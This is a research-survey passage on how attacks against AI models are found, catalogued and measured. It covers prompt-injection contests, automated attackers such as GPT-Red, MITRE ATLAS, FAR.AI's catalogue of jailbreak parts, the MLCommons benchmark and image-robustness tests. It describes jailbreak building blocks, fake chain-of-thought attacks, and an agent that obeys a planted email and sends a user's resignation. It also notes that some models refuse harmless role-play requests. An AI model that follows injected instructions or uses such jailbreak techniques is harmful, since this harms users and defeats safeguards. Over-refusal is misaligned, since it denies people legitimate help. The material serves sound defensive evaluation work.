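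Prizes influence where people look for attacks. HackAPrompt doubled the points for attacks on ChatGPT, and participants tried about 277,000 prompts on it, compared with 56,000 on GPT-3, although GPT-3 was the default choice. Later contests turned to agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being first. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of the time. Some of their strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, which suggests that different companies' models share some weaknesses. The organiser, Gray Swan, now repeats its prompt-injection contest every few months, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions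 a further three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents as companies sell them.

Automated search can try many more attacks than people can, but it used to lack variety. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* observed that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that did not work. More recent systems do better. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to attack its browser agent by rewarding successful attacks. The attacker tries each injection on a simulated agent, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the text before settling on a final version. It found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions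 in a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

A successor trained against defending models that were learning at the same time, so it had to keep finding new attacks as they improved. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that an early version discovered "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which imitate the model's own reasoning. They succeeded up to 95% of the time or more against GPT-5.1, contradicting the assumption that a model can tell its own reasoning from a forgery.

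OpenAI also had GPT-Red and human red-teamers attack GPT-5.1 in a copy of an earlier prompt-injection contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%. OpenAI does not state how many attempts each side made, and such comparisons are easy to skew. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), for example, human entrants had to ensure that the user's task was still completed, but automated attacks did not.

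Some automated systems look for better methods of attack rather than for single attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote new search algorithms for white-box attacks. Against one safety model, the best algorithm succeeded on 80% of the dangerous requests held back for testing, while none of the more than 30 existing algorithms exceeded 50%. Anyone who had tested that model with only the existing algorithms would have overestimated how hard it was to break. But a better algorithm for searching the same set of inputs is not by itself a new kind of attack. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) describes a program designed more directly to find new kinds. The program keeps a record of hypotheses about why an agent might fail, and divides its effort between proposing new mechanisms, exploring confirmed ones and checking whether they work elsewhere.

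People still seem well suited to finding odd tricks like Context Overflow, because they can draw on anything they know about how a system works. Automated search is strongest when a program can check success and the attack requires patience. OpenAI's browser attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. A program trained to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go player, found weaknesses that strong human players had not exposed.

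### Watching systems in use

In 2023 people reported on Twitter that Bing Chat could not repeat a marker that language models use to show where a text ends. Greshake and colleagues turned this into an attack by planting an instruction to begin every sentence with the marker. Bing Chat then often returned search links with no text. The system's design relied on the marker appearing only where a text ended.

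The idea of indirect prompt injection came partly from accidents. Material from the web had already made chatbots hostile, and Greshake and colleagues asked what somebody could do with such material on purpose. Companies can also learn directly from attackers. OpenAI says that when it sees outsiders using a technique, it can give that technique to its automated attacker to imitate and build on.

Public accounts of real incidents rarely give enough detail to show whether an attack was new. CybersecAsia reports that researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, which suggests that testing before release had not been sufficient. It also reports that Google removed 18 Chrome extensions after the security company Palo Alto Networks flagged them for helping users attempt jailbreaks. Such ready-made tools mean that jailbreak attempts don't come only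 from skilled individuals. CybersecAsia does not explain the technique used in either case.

### What each route misses

Researchers tend to question assumptions that have already been stated mathematically. The three image studies replaced one limit on the input with another, and none considered an attacker who tampers with training data. Other researchers can also overlook their findings. Engstrom and colleagues credit Fawzi and Frossard with showing in 2015 that small rotations and shifts fool neural networks. Two years later, Mądry and colleagues published a defence that did not cover them.

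Researchers need access to a product to study a new use of a model. Greshake and colleagues could not test Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins because they had no access. Unless researchers build a mock version in advance, as Greshake's group did for search and email, the first tests come after people are already using the product.

A search finds only the attacks that its scoring counts as successes. HackAPrompt did not directly test attacks that overload a system or extract its training data, because participants won by producing a phrase or a key. *Agent Hacks Agents* can invent new mechanisms, but its operators still choose the entry point and the judge. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety. Nobody solved HackAPrompt's tenth challenge, which allowed only emojis as input, yet the organisers and many contestants believed a solution existed.

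Observation misses attacks that leave no visible trace. A chatbot that resigns on a user's behalf will attract attention, but one that sends data elsewhere before answering the user's question may not. Criminals who profit from such an attack have good reason to keep it secret, so defenders may not learn of it until someone else discovers it independently.

Defenders keep attacks secret as well. OpenAI does not release GPT-Red, and the organisers of the 2026 agent competition published only 95 successful attacks, all against the open model Qwen and none effective against any closed model. This makes attacks harder to copy, but it also prevents other developers from testing their systems against the unpublished ones. Even people who want to report an attack to a company may be unable to do so or may receive no reply. Adversa AI reported its encryption attack to xAI in June 2026 and, according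 to SecurityWeek, had received no response by the time it went public in August. It could not report the attack to Google because Google's vulnerability reporting programme excludes jailbreaks.

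## How are new attacks catalogued, and what do the catalogues miss?

Other developers can prepare for a reported attack only if they hear about it, and news spreads slowly through surveys. NIST published a draft of the next edition of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues on 9 November 2026, nearly 20 months after the previous edition. Catalogue makers can add entries faster, and some use them to test models. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, catalogues what attackers do to AI systems. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, breaks jailbreaks into parts and recombines them. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, measures how much a sample of known jailbreaks weakens a model.

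### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of the methods hackers use against ordinary computer systems. ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic, which is the attacker's goal at a given stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data. Each tactic has a list of techniques for achieving it, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. Case studies describe particular attacks as sequences of techniques.

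Suppose a planted email makes an AI office assistant send a customer list to a stranger. An analyst could record the email as prompt injection and the sending as exfiltration (data theft) through an agent's tool. A security team that can't reliably stop the injection can then look for ways to block the exfiltration.

In September 2025 MITRE began to grade the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the release notes for ATLAS, define three grades:

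- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-teaming exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

A team with little time can start with the techniques that criminals already use. But the grades measure evidence, not danger, so a technique that leaves no trace stays at a lower grade no matter how common it is.

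ATLAS has grown quickly. The September 2025 release contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. According to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, the November release had 16 tactics and 84 techniques. The data file that MITRE (2026) issued in late May has 16 tactics and 101 techniques, about 50% more techniques than in September.

Much of the growth in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue concerns agents. In September 2025, MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques developed with the security company Zenity, nearly all for attacks against agents. They include poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration and stealing passwords from the documents it can search. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) say that a project involving 16 companies, including Microsoft, Siemens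 and several banks, contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. Most of these companies use or protect AI systems rather than build the leading models, which may be one reason so many entries concern stolen data and credentials.

MITRE's ATLAS list can grow faster than attackers invent new attacks, because MITRE sometimes divides existing entries. It also renames them, as when "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation" because products had changed. Entries can also come long after the research. MITRE added its entry for memory poisoning more than two years after Greshake and colleagues had tried prompt injection on applications with memory. ATLAS already had a general entry for prompt injection, but a developer reading it might not have thought about an agent's memory.

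### How an attack gets into ATLAS

Anyone can propose a technique, a mitigation or a case study for ATLAS. Its website automatically checks that an uploaded case study contains the required fields (MITRE, 2021), but people have to judge whether the attack is new and the account is true.

MITRE describes this judgement more fully for ATT&CK, where it asks contributors to search the existing entries first, name the ones they checked, and explain why their example is different. If an existing technique covers the example, MITRE does not create a new one, though it may use the example to strengthen the old entry. ATLAS probably works in much the same way. Reusing entries keeps the list short enough to use, but a reviewer who files a new trick under a broad existing heading may hide the detail that makes existing defences fail, as with the spammers who put their text into images.

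MITRE's staff also look for techniques themselves. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, February 2026) describes how the staff studied incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous supervision. They matched the steps in each incident to ATLAS techniques and drew them as a flow chart. The chart showed which techniques the attackers depended on most, and these are good places to put a defence.

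Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases and published a first "rapid response report" on a new incident. ATT&CK, by comparison, changes about every six months. More frequent releases shorten the delay between when an incident is reported and when it appears in the catalogue.

### Jailbreaks in 67 parts

ATLAS describes techniques in general terms, so a developer cannot run its entries directly against a model. A list of complete jailbreak prompts would be easier to run but would soon go out of date, because developers patch the exact prompts that circulate. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, therefore catalogued the parts that people use to build jailbreaks. They took most of the 67 parts from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and rewrote them so that each works with any request.

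- The 23 core strategies carry the harmful request. One of them presents the request as a gap to be filled in a made-up technical book.
- The 21 augmentations make the attack stronger without carrying the request, for example by giving the model a persona or inventing earlier replies in which it complied.
- The 17 transformations change the form of the content, for example by encoding the text or turning it into an image.
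- The 6 follow-ups are fixed messages for use after the model's first answer, such as a request for more detail.

A program builds each variant from one core strategy, any selection of augmentations, at most one transformation and at most one follow-up. If all the parts fitted together, there would be

23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 ≈ 6 billion

variants, where 18 and 7 include the option of leaving that part out. Some parts don't fit together, and Timm and colleagues put the number of valid variants at more than 100 million. Hardly any of these can have appeared in public as complete prompts.

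FAR.AI uses the catalogue to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires developers to ensure that no known or easily found jailbreak of these kinds reliably makes a model help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Timm and colleagues state that a model may still be insecure even if it meets the standard. Failing the standard means that the model has a weakness that other companies' published defences could have prevented.

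### The July 2026 test

Timm and colleagues tested four leading models with 1,500 variants. A program chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500 from parts that tend to work. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about evenly.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas (radiological and nuclear weapons counted as one). Half were technical requests whose answers would be dangerous whatever the stated purpose, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half stated a harmful aim openly. Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three stages:

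1. They ran each variant on 8 requests per area and kept it for that model and area if it succeeded on at least 4.
2. They ran the survivors on 24 other requests and again required at least half to succeed.
3. They ran the remaining variants on all 72 requests. A variant that succeeded on at least 75% of them, or 54, counted as a universal jailbreak.

A variant had to pass this test in only one area to enter the total for a model.

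| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided variants | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five areas, the success rates of random and expert-guided variants rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.93, so the expert did not uncover a different set of weaknesses. The expert mostly saved effort by leaving out parts that do little or make an attack worse.

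The counts may well be too low. Three automated evaluators scored each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and the researchers compared the scores with human judgements of 600 answers. The evaluators wrongly reported a success in 2.3% of failed attempts but missed 23.6% of real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a variant that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fall short of the threshold. This may help explain why Grok 4.5 yielded no universal jailbreak in biology, although it was the weakest model overall. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the expert-guided variants included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3.

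The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol need similar care, because when a random sample of 1,000 contains no successes, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In a space of 100 million variants, there could be as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The test shows that they are rare enough that finding one by blind search would take many attempts, which is an achievement, but it doesn't show that none exist.

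The results describe the models as of July, and FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release. New versions don't always improve. Grok 4.5 had none of the biology jailbreaks found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many universal jailbreaks in each of the other four areas.

### What a jailbreak costs

The averages in the table are simple: the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They understate the difficulty if most of those jailbreaks are versions of one idea, because an attacker then has only one weakness to look for. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost to an attacker who needs a single jailbreak and wants to be sure that it is reliable. This attacker tries each variant on 8 requests and tests it on a total of 103 only if it passes. The expected cost is

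c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × n × r,

where c is the price of one attempt, s the share of variants that pass the first check, n the number of variants the attacker expects to go through, and r a correction for near-duplicates, which is 1 if all the successful variants are different. If a tenth of the variants pass, the attacker makes 17.5 attempts per variant on average instead of 103.

By this estimate, a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks costs $206 with Grok 4.5 and $581 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skipping the first check would raise those costs to $954 and about $6,200. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives only $24 for Grok 4.5 in the same area. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the figures are better for comparing models than as prices. They also apply only to attackers who already have FAR.AI's software.

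The announcement also describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as extracting harmful information in every area tested. The report supports a narrower claim, because it found no variant that met the 75% threshold for that model in biology.

### The MLCommons benchmark

FAR.AI tests whether an attacker who tries many jailbreaks can find a reliable one. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) instead measure how much the typical known jailbreak weakens a model. They tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three had 31 billion parameters or fewer, and five were larger.

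One taxonomy sorts jailbreaks by how they work, with fixed rules for deciding where each belongs. Its categories include role-play and templates, wrappers and schemas (which put a request inside a structured format), and content framing and deception. A separate list sorts possible harms into eleven hazards, such as violent crime, hate and privacy violations. Keeping the lists separate lets researchers try the same kind of attack on every hazard and compare the results.

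They chose 24 harmful prompts for each hazard, 264 in all. They gave each model the plain prompts, then used jailbreak techniques to rewrite the same prompts and tested the model again. They call the difference the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of acceptable answers to plain prompts − share of acceptable answers to attacked prompts.

On average, the share of acceptable answers fell from 88.92% to 81.35%. Attacks using role-play, templates, wrappers and schemas succeeded most often. Unsafe answers increased most for violent crimes and weapons capable of mass harm.

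The gap differed greatly between models. The three smaller ones had a mean gap of about 21 points, which, given the overall average, implies that the five larger ones hardly changed on average. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have been robust, failed to understand the rewritten prompts, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, whatever it asked for. A model that refuses this way scores well on this measure, but it could also reject a harmless request that uses role-play. Maple and colleagues therefore recommend reading the scores alongside measures of what a model can do, since a system that does nothing is trivially safe.

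The researchers implemented twelve attacks but left the one for content framing and deception out of the figures because their automated evaluator could not assess it properly. They also found that language models used as judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe, the opposite of the main error in FAR.AI's test. A small average gap is also weak evidence about the worst case. A real attacker would keep using whichever jailbreak worked, so a model that resisted ten attacks but failed against the eleventh would still be easy to misuse.

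### New combinations and new parts

A program can create new attacks by recombining known parts, and such combinations can be dangerous, as with Laidlaw and Feizi's combined changes to images. The results for Grok and Gemini suggest that developers who patch only complete prompts will miss most of these combinations.

But the program can only recombine parts already on its list. If FAR.AI had compiled its catalogue before anyone thought of hiding instructions in web pages, recombining role-plays, encodings and follow-ups billions of times would not have produced an indirect prompt injection, because every variant would have come from the user. MLCommons has the same limit by design, since it takes its attacks from published work and community submissions and does not develop new ones.

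The July test also delivered every variant as a chat message, in some cases followed by a fixed second message, and gave the models no tools. It therefore could not detect the kind of weakness that Kumar and Maple found in coding assistants. MLCommons likewise tests single text messages and leaves out agents, images, longer conversations and poisoned training data. ATLAS covers more of these routes of attack, but its entries do not measure how well a given model would resist them.

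Both test catalogues also leave out adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues exclude any method that tries a prompt on the target, studies the response and adjusts the prompt, because running such a search for every variant and request would take too many resources. In The Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI acknowledged choosing an easier test than the hardest possible one.

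This choice probably exaggerates robustness most for the strongest models. Timm and colleagues note that fixed attacks tend to stop making progress against well-defended targets, while adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against them. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers at the UK AI Security Institute had broken the safeguards of every frontier model they tried, though those models were from an earlier generation. The lower bound of $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore applies to an attacker who searches at random through FAR.AI's parts. A skilled attacker who learns from each refusal might pay more or less, and the test doesn't show which.

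Publication also changes what a catalogue measures. Developers can train on the published entries, and a good score may then reflect only that training. FAR.AI reduces this problem by rewriting its sources and drawing variants from a very large space. Hardening a model against all 67 parts, in any combination, would be useful, but its score would still be little evidence of how well it resists a part outside the catalogue.

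### How much should a catalogue reveal?

MITRE publishes all of ATLAS, including a machine-readable version. Publishing it carries a fairly small risk because the entries only outline methods, and the case studies often describe attacks that criminals or researchers have already carried out. Learning that attackers poison agents' memories helps a security team more than it helps an attacker, who still has to make the attack work.

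MLCommons publishes its methods and results but withholds the exact prompts, templates, rewriting procedures and code. Maple and colleagues argue that releasing these details could help people misuse models and let developers tune their models to the test. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the evidence under controlled conditions. FAR.AI follows a similar policy. It sent the unredacted report to leading AI companies before publication and offers it on request to governments, AI safety institutes, frontier model developers and established security researchers.

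One argument for publishing more is that attackers already have much of the material. According to FAR.AI's announcement, anyone could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine. Withholding them mainly hampers people who would use them for defence, including small developers and students with no contacts at the large companies. It also makes results harder to check, because nobody outside the approved group can tell whether MLCommons chose representative attacks or implemented them well, and a badly built jailbreak makes a model look safer than it is.

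However, a tested catalogue adds information that its sources lack about which parts work best, on which models and in which combinations. In FAR.AI's own figures, a red-teamer who knew roughly what worked produced universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 twelve times as often as random choice did, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro about 26 times as often. Publishing a ranked list would give some of that advantage to anyone who read it. Timm and colleagues replace the names of individual parts with numbers in their chart of how much each one contributes.

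The names and mechanisms of attacks therefore seem safe enough to publish in most cases, and defenders need them. Working prompts and rankings seem riskier to publish, at least while the affected models are still in use. A company that runs its own model can close a gap within days or weeks and might then agree to publication. The developer of an open-weight model cannot repair copies already downloaded, so an effective prompt may keep working on them for years. All eight models in the MLCommons benchmark were open-weight. Their developers and the many businesses that run such models have the most to lose from full publication, but they also badly need the details, because no one else will add safeguards to their copies. Both organisations can already share withheld material with people they trust. Extending that access to businesses that run open-weight models would help them more than a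 public list of prompts, provided that somebody checks who is requesting it.

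## How can robustness to an unknown attack be measured?

Since nobody can test a model against an attack that does not exist yet, researchers can instead use existing attacks withheld from its developer. The ImageNet-UA benchmark follows this rule. It is named after ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and its 2019 and 2023 versions use different attacks and scores.

### The 2019 version

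An accuracy of 30% may be good against a severe attack and poor against a mild one. Kang and colleagues therefore compared each model with models that had trained on the attack in question. For an attack A at six strengths ε₁ to ε₆, their score is

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)].

UAR stands for "unforeseen attack robustness". Acc is the tested model's accuracy, and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training against attack A achieved. If the tested model's six accuracies add up to 150 and the ATA values add up to 300, the UAR is 50. A score near 100 means that the defender lost almost no accuracy by not knowing about the attack.

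The test uses six attack strengths because too narrow a range can reverse the conclusion, as OpenAI warned in its 2019 announcement of the work. One model trained on L2 noise seemed to resist warped images well, but only while the warps were small. Kang and colleagues started each range where the attack barely lowered the accuracy of a model trained on it, and ended it where such a model's accuracy fell below 25% or people could no longer recognise the pictures.

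A revised version of the paper averaged the UAR over six attacks: L1 noise (where the total size of the changes is limited), warps, and four attacks the researchers designed, called JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, an ordinary model averaged 14.0 and the best model trained on L2 noise averaged 50.7.

A separate measure is useful because a model can become more robust to the attack used in training while becoming less robust to others. When Kang and colleagues raised the noise limit in L∞ training from 4 to 32 steps on the 0–255 scale, the model's UAR against L∞ noise rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but its average UAR over the six held-out attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8.

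### How an attack chooses its settings

The 2023 version by Kaufmann and colleagues contains 19 attacks. They adapted one from the warps of Xiao and colleagues and count the other 18 as new, although four had already appeared in the earlier version. Eight of the 19 make up the main test. The other eleven, which include blur, fog and whirlpools, are for developers to use when tuning their defences.

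All 19 attacks work in the same way. A function A takes an image x and a list of hidden settings δ, and returns an altered image. The attacker looks for the settings that do the most harm:

choose δ to maximise L(θ, A(x, δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The perturbation set S(x) contains every image that A can make from x with settings inside the limit. Because the limit applies to the settings rather than the pixels, an altered image may be far from the original by the usual Lp measures.

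In the Snow attack, the settings control the brightness of individual snowflakes:

1. The program creates a grid that is empty except for a few randomly placed values.
2. A filter turns each value into a snowflake, and the program adds the flakes to the photograph.
3. Projected gradient descent brightens or dims the flakes over 100 rounds to make the model more wrong, keeping the combined L2 size of the values within the limit.

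Most of the loss in accuracy comes from optimising the attack's settings against the model. In one comparison, a model was still 74.1% accurate after 1,000 random settings were tried on each image, but only 7.2% accurate after a gradient search. Optimisation can also change which model scores higher. With random settings, an ordinary ResNet-50 (a widely used image classifier) was 55.2% accurate and a version trained on L2 noise was 43.2% accurate. With optimised settings, the ordinary model scored 1.6% and the trained one 13.9%.

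### The eight core attacks and the UA2 score

Kaufmann and colleagues chose the eight core attacks for their variety and because they work on both small and large models.

- Wood overlays rings that resemble the grain of wood.
- Glitch greys out the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each bar.
- JPEG alters the image in its compressed form and then decompresses it.
- Gabor covers parts of the image with patterned noise.
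- Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons and adjusts their colours and borders.
- Pixel makes the image look blocky, more so in some places than in others.
- Elastic warps the image smoothly.
- Snow adds snowflakes.

The score, UA2 ("unforeseen adversarial accuracy"), is the plain average of a model's accuracy under the eight attacks:

UA2 = ⅛ × [Acc(JPEG) + Acc(Elastic) + Acc(Wood) + Acc(Glitch) + Acc(Kaleidoscope) + Acc(Pixel) + Acc(Snow) + Acc(Gabor)].

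Unlike the UAR, it does not involve comparison with specialist models. Each attack has low, medium and high strengths, and the main score uses the medium strength.

A model's errors reveal little about its robustness if the attack has made the images unrecognisable, so people were also asked to label the attacked images, choosing from several options. They chose correctly for 91.2% of the attacked images and 95.4% of the originals. The exception was the Glitch attack, where they labelled only 80.2% of images correctly and judged another 16% corrupted or ambiguous. Some of a model's errors on Glitch are therefore due to unclear images rather than a lack of robustness.

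The table gives some of the results of Kaufmann and colleagues at medium strength. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | UA2 | Lowest of the eight scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 (JPEG and Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training at 8/255 | 54.5 | 10.0 | 0.7 (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 (Kaleidoscope) |
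| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 19.2 | 0.0 (JPEG) |
| ViT-base, L∞ training at 4/255 | 76.8 | 25.8 | 8.1 (Kaleidoscope) |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 27.7 | 14.2 (Snow) |

Adversarial training raised the ResNet-50's score from 1.6% to 10.0% or 13.9%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 20 points. Some special training methods do better than plain adversarial training. DINOv2, which learned from a very large collection of images without labels, scored highest with no adversarial training, but it still got more than 70% of attacked pictures wrong.

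DINOv2's lead may be partly due to a weak attack. Under L∞ noise, its accuracy fell only from 16.7% at a limit of 2/255 to 14.4% at 8/255. A larger limit gives the attacker far more to choose from, so a bigger drop would be expected, and the L∞-trained ResNet-50 fell from 46.8% to 23.9% between the same limits. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger search methods. It reduced DINOv2 to 0.0% at every limit, while the trained ResNet-50 lost only about five points at 4/255. The original search had apparently got stuck on DINOv2. The eight core attacks use the same kind of search, so the 27.7% may also be too high. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because someone may yet find a stronger attack.

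### What an average hides

The main weakness of UA2 is that an average can hide near-total failure against one attack. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern classifier, scores 0.0, 39.1, 34.4, 21.4, 16.1, 15.5, 4.0 and 23.1 on the eight attacks, in the order of the formula. Its average is 19.2%, nearly twice that of the L∞-trained ResNet-50, even though the JPEG attack fools it practically every time.

The average score over the eight attacks is the accuracy to expect against an attacker who picks one of them at random and uses it on every picture. An attacker who can study the model would use whichever attack works best. If that attacker has to use one attack for all pictures, the model's accuracy is its lowest score. An attacker who can choose a different attack for each picture can fool the model on more pictures. Union accuracy, the share of pictures the model classifies correctly under every attack,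 measures robustness in this case. Suppose one attack fools a model on half of the pictures and a second attack fools it on the other half. The average and the lowest score are both 50%, but the union accuracy is 0%.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, measured both average and union accuracy on CIFAR-10. They used the eight core attacks plus L2 noise, L∞ noise, recolouring and a second kind of warp. A model trained on L2 noise had an average accuracy of 44.25% over the twelve attacks and a union accuracy of 0.10%. A model trained on L∞ noise averaged 48.66%, with a union accuracy of 1.31%. The best union accuracy among the ten models compared was 8.36%. That model's lowest accuracy against any single attack was 26.57%, about three times its accuracy against an attacker who could choose any of the twelve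 attacks for each image.

### MultiRobustBench

The main finding of *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) is the gap between models' average and worst-case robustness. They tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against 180 attacks, made up of nine types at 20 strengths each. The nine types were three kinds of Lp noise, recolouring, two kinds of warp, two JPEG attacks, and changes limited by LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to a neural network.

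Dai and colleagues classify each test by comparing the attacks used in it with those the defender may learn from. The defender has full knowledge if the two sets are the same, partial knowledge if they overlap but differ, and no knowledge if they do not overlap. ImageNet-UA requires that the defender have no knowledge of the test attacks. MultiRobustBench also allows partial knowledge, which Dai and colleagues consider more realistic for image classifiers because a real attacker can use old attacks as well as new ones. None of the 16 models tested on MultiRobustBench had trained on more than a fraction of its 180 attacks.

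The scoring resembles the UAR. For each attack P, the competitiveness ratio is

CR(P) = 100 × Acc(P) / Acc*(P),

where Acc*(P) is the accuracy of a small reference model trained on P. One ranking uses a model's average ratio over the 180 attacks, and another uses its lowest.

The highest average was 67.76. A different model had the highest worst-case score, meaning its lowest ratio under any attack, at 3.30. Because Acc*(P) cannot exceed 100%, a ratio of 3.30 means an accuracy of at most 3.3%. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so random guessing would give about 10%. Each of the 16 models therefore did worse than random guessing under at least one attack. The three models with the highest worst-case scores ranked fourth, fifth and sixth on the average, and they had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images.

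Warps were the hardest attacks to resist. On Elastic, no model's average ratio exceeded 38.48. The benchmark also measures how suddenly a defence fails. It compares attacks the model trained on with others of nearly equal difficulty, and divides the change in accuracy by the difference in difficulty. Lower values are better. The model with the best average had a largest value of about 1,901. The runner-up was almost as good on average, at 65.44, but its largest value was only 458. A developer who expects attackers to vary their methods slightly might sensibly prefer the runner-up.

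Dai and colleagues found that adding a million synthetic training images raised the average ratio but hardly changed the lowest. Longer training raised the average but reduced the lowest, because the models became weaker against Elastic. Larger models also tended to do worse than smaller ones, perhaps because they overfitted to the training attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues found the opposite for ConvNeXt-V2, whose UA2 rose from 9.8% with 29 million parameters to 19.1% with 198 million. The results may differ because the ConvNeXt-V2 models had not trained on any attacks, so they could not overfit to them.

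### Held-out attacks in network security

Researchers have also held out attacks for testing in other fields, including language model defences. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) applied the method to intrusion detectors, programs that look for attacks in records of network traffic. The data contained six families of attack, such as port scans and password guessing. Zaro trained four kinds of detector on five families, tested them on the sixth, and repeated this until every family had been left out once.

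Zaro had originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones, and included the held-out families only to check that the substitute was realistic. It was not. When all six families were in the training data, the detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of attacks after the strongest alterations within a realistic limit. They caught far fewer attacks from a family they had never seen:

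| Detector | Attacks caught from held-out families |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 22.8% |

The first two detectors are both built from decision trees and both scored about 99.7% on altered attacks, but one caught nearly twice as many unseen attacks as the other. A test that only varies known attacks would not have shown this difference. The gap between scores on altered and unseen attacks appeared again in a second collection of traffic, where it ranged from 16 to 68 percentage points.

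### Are published attacks still unforeseen?

As with published jailbreaks, a developer could train on the ImageNet-UA attacks and get a high score that is little evidence of robustness to unknown attacks. The benchmark forbids this but relies on developers' honesty. Even an honest researcher can break the rule by accident, for example by trying twenty defences and publishing the one with the best UA2. This uses the test attacks to choose a defence, even if no model trained on them. The benchmark includes eleven spare attacks partly so that developers can make such choices without using the test attacks.

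Publishing a benchmark's attacks weakens the evidence from high scores much more than the evidence from low ones. A model that fails against an attack its developer could have read about years ago is certainly vulnerable, so the low scores in both benchmarks are still good evidence of weakness. A high score achieved today would deserve more suspicion than the same score in 2023. Dai and colleagues planned to add new attacks to MultiRobustBench as others invent them, which would help. Zaro's rotation is another partial solution, because it tests a detector on a family missing from its training data. But the researcher still sees the results for every family and can choose a design that happens to suit them.

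### How representative are the attacks?

A benchmark's designers can include only attacks they have thought of. Kaufmann and colleagues wanted attacks that run quickly and work with gradient search, so they left out those that need brute force, such as the rotations of Engstrom and colleagues. All eight of their core attacks alter a single image given to a trained model. Kang and colleagues acknowledged that their smaller set was not exhaustive.

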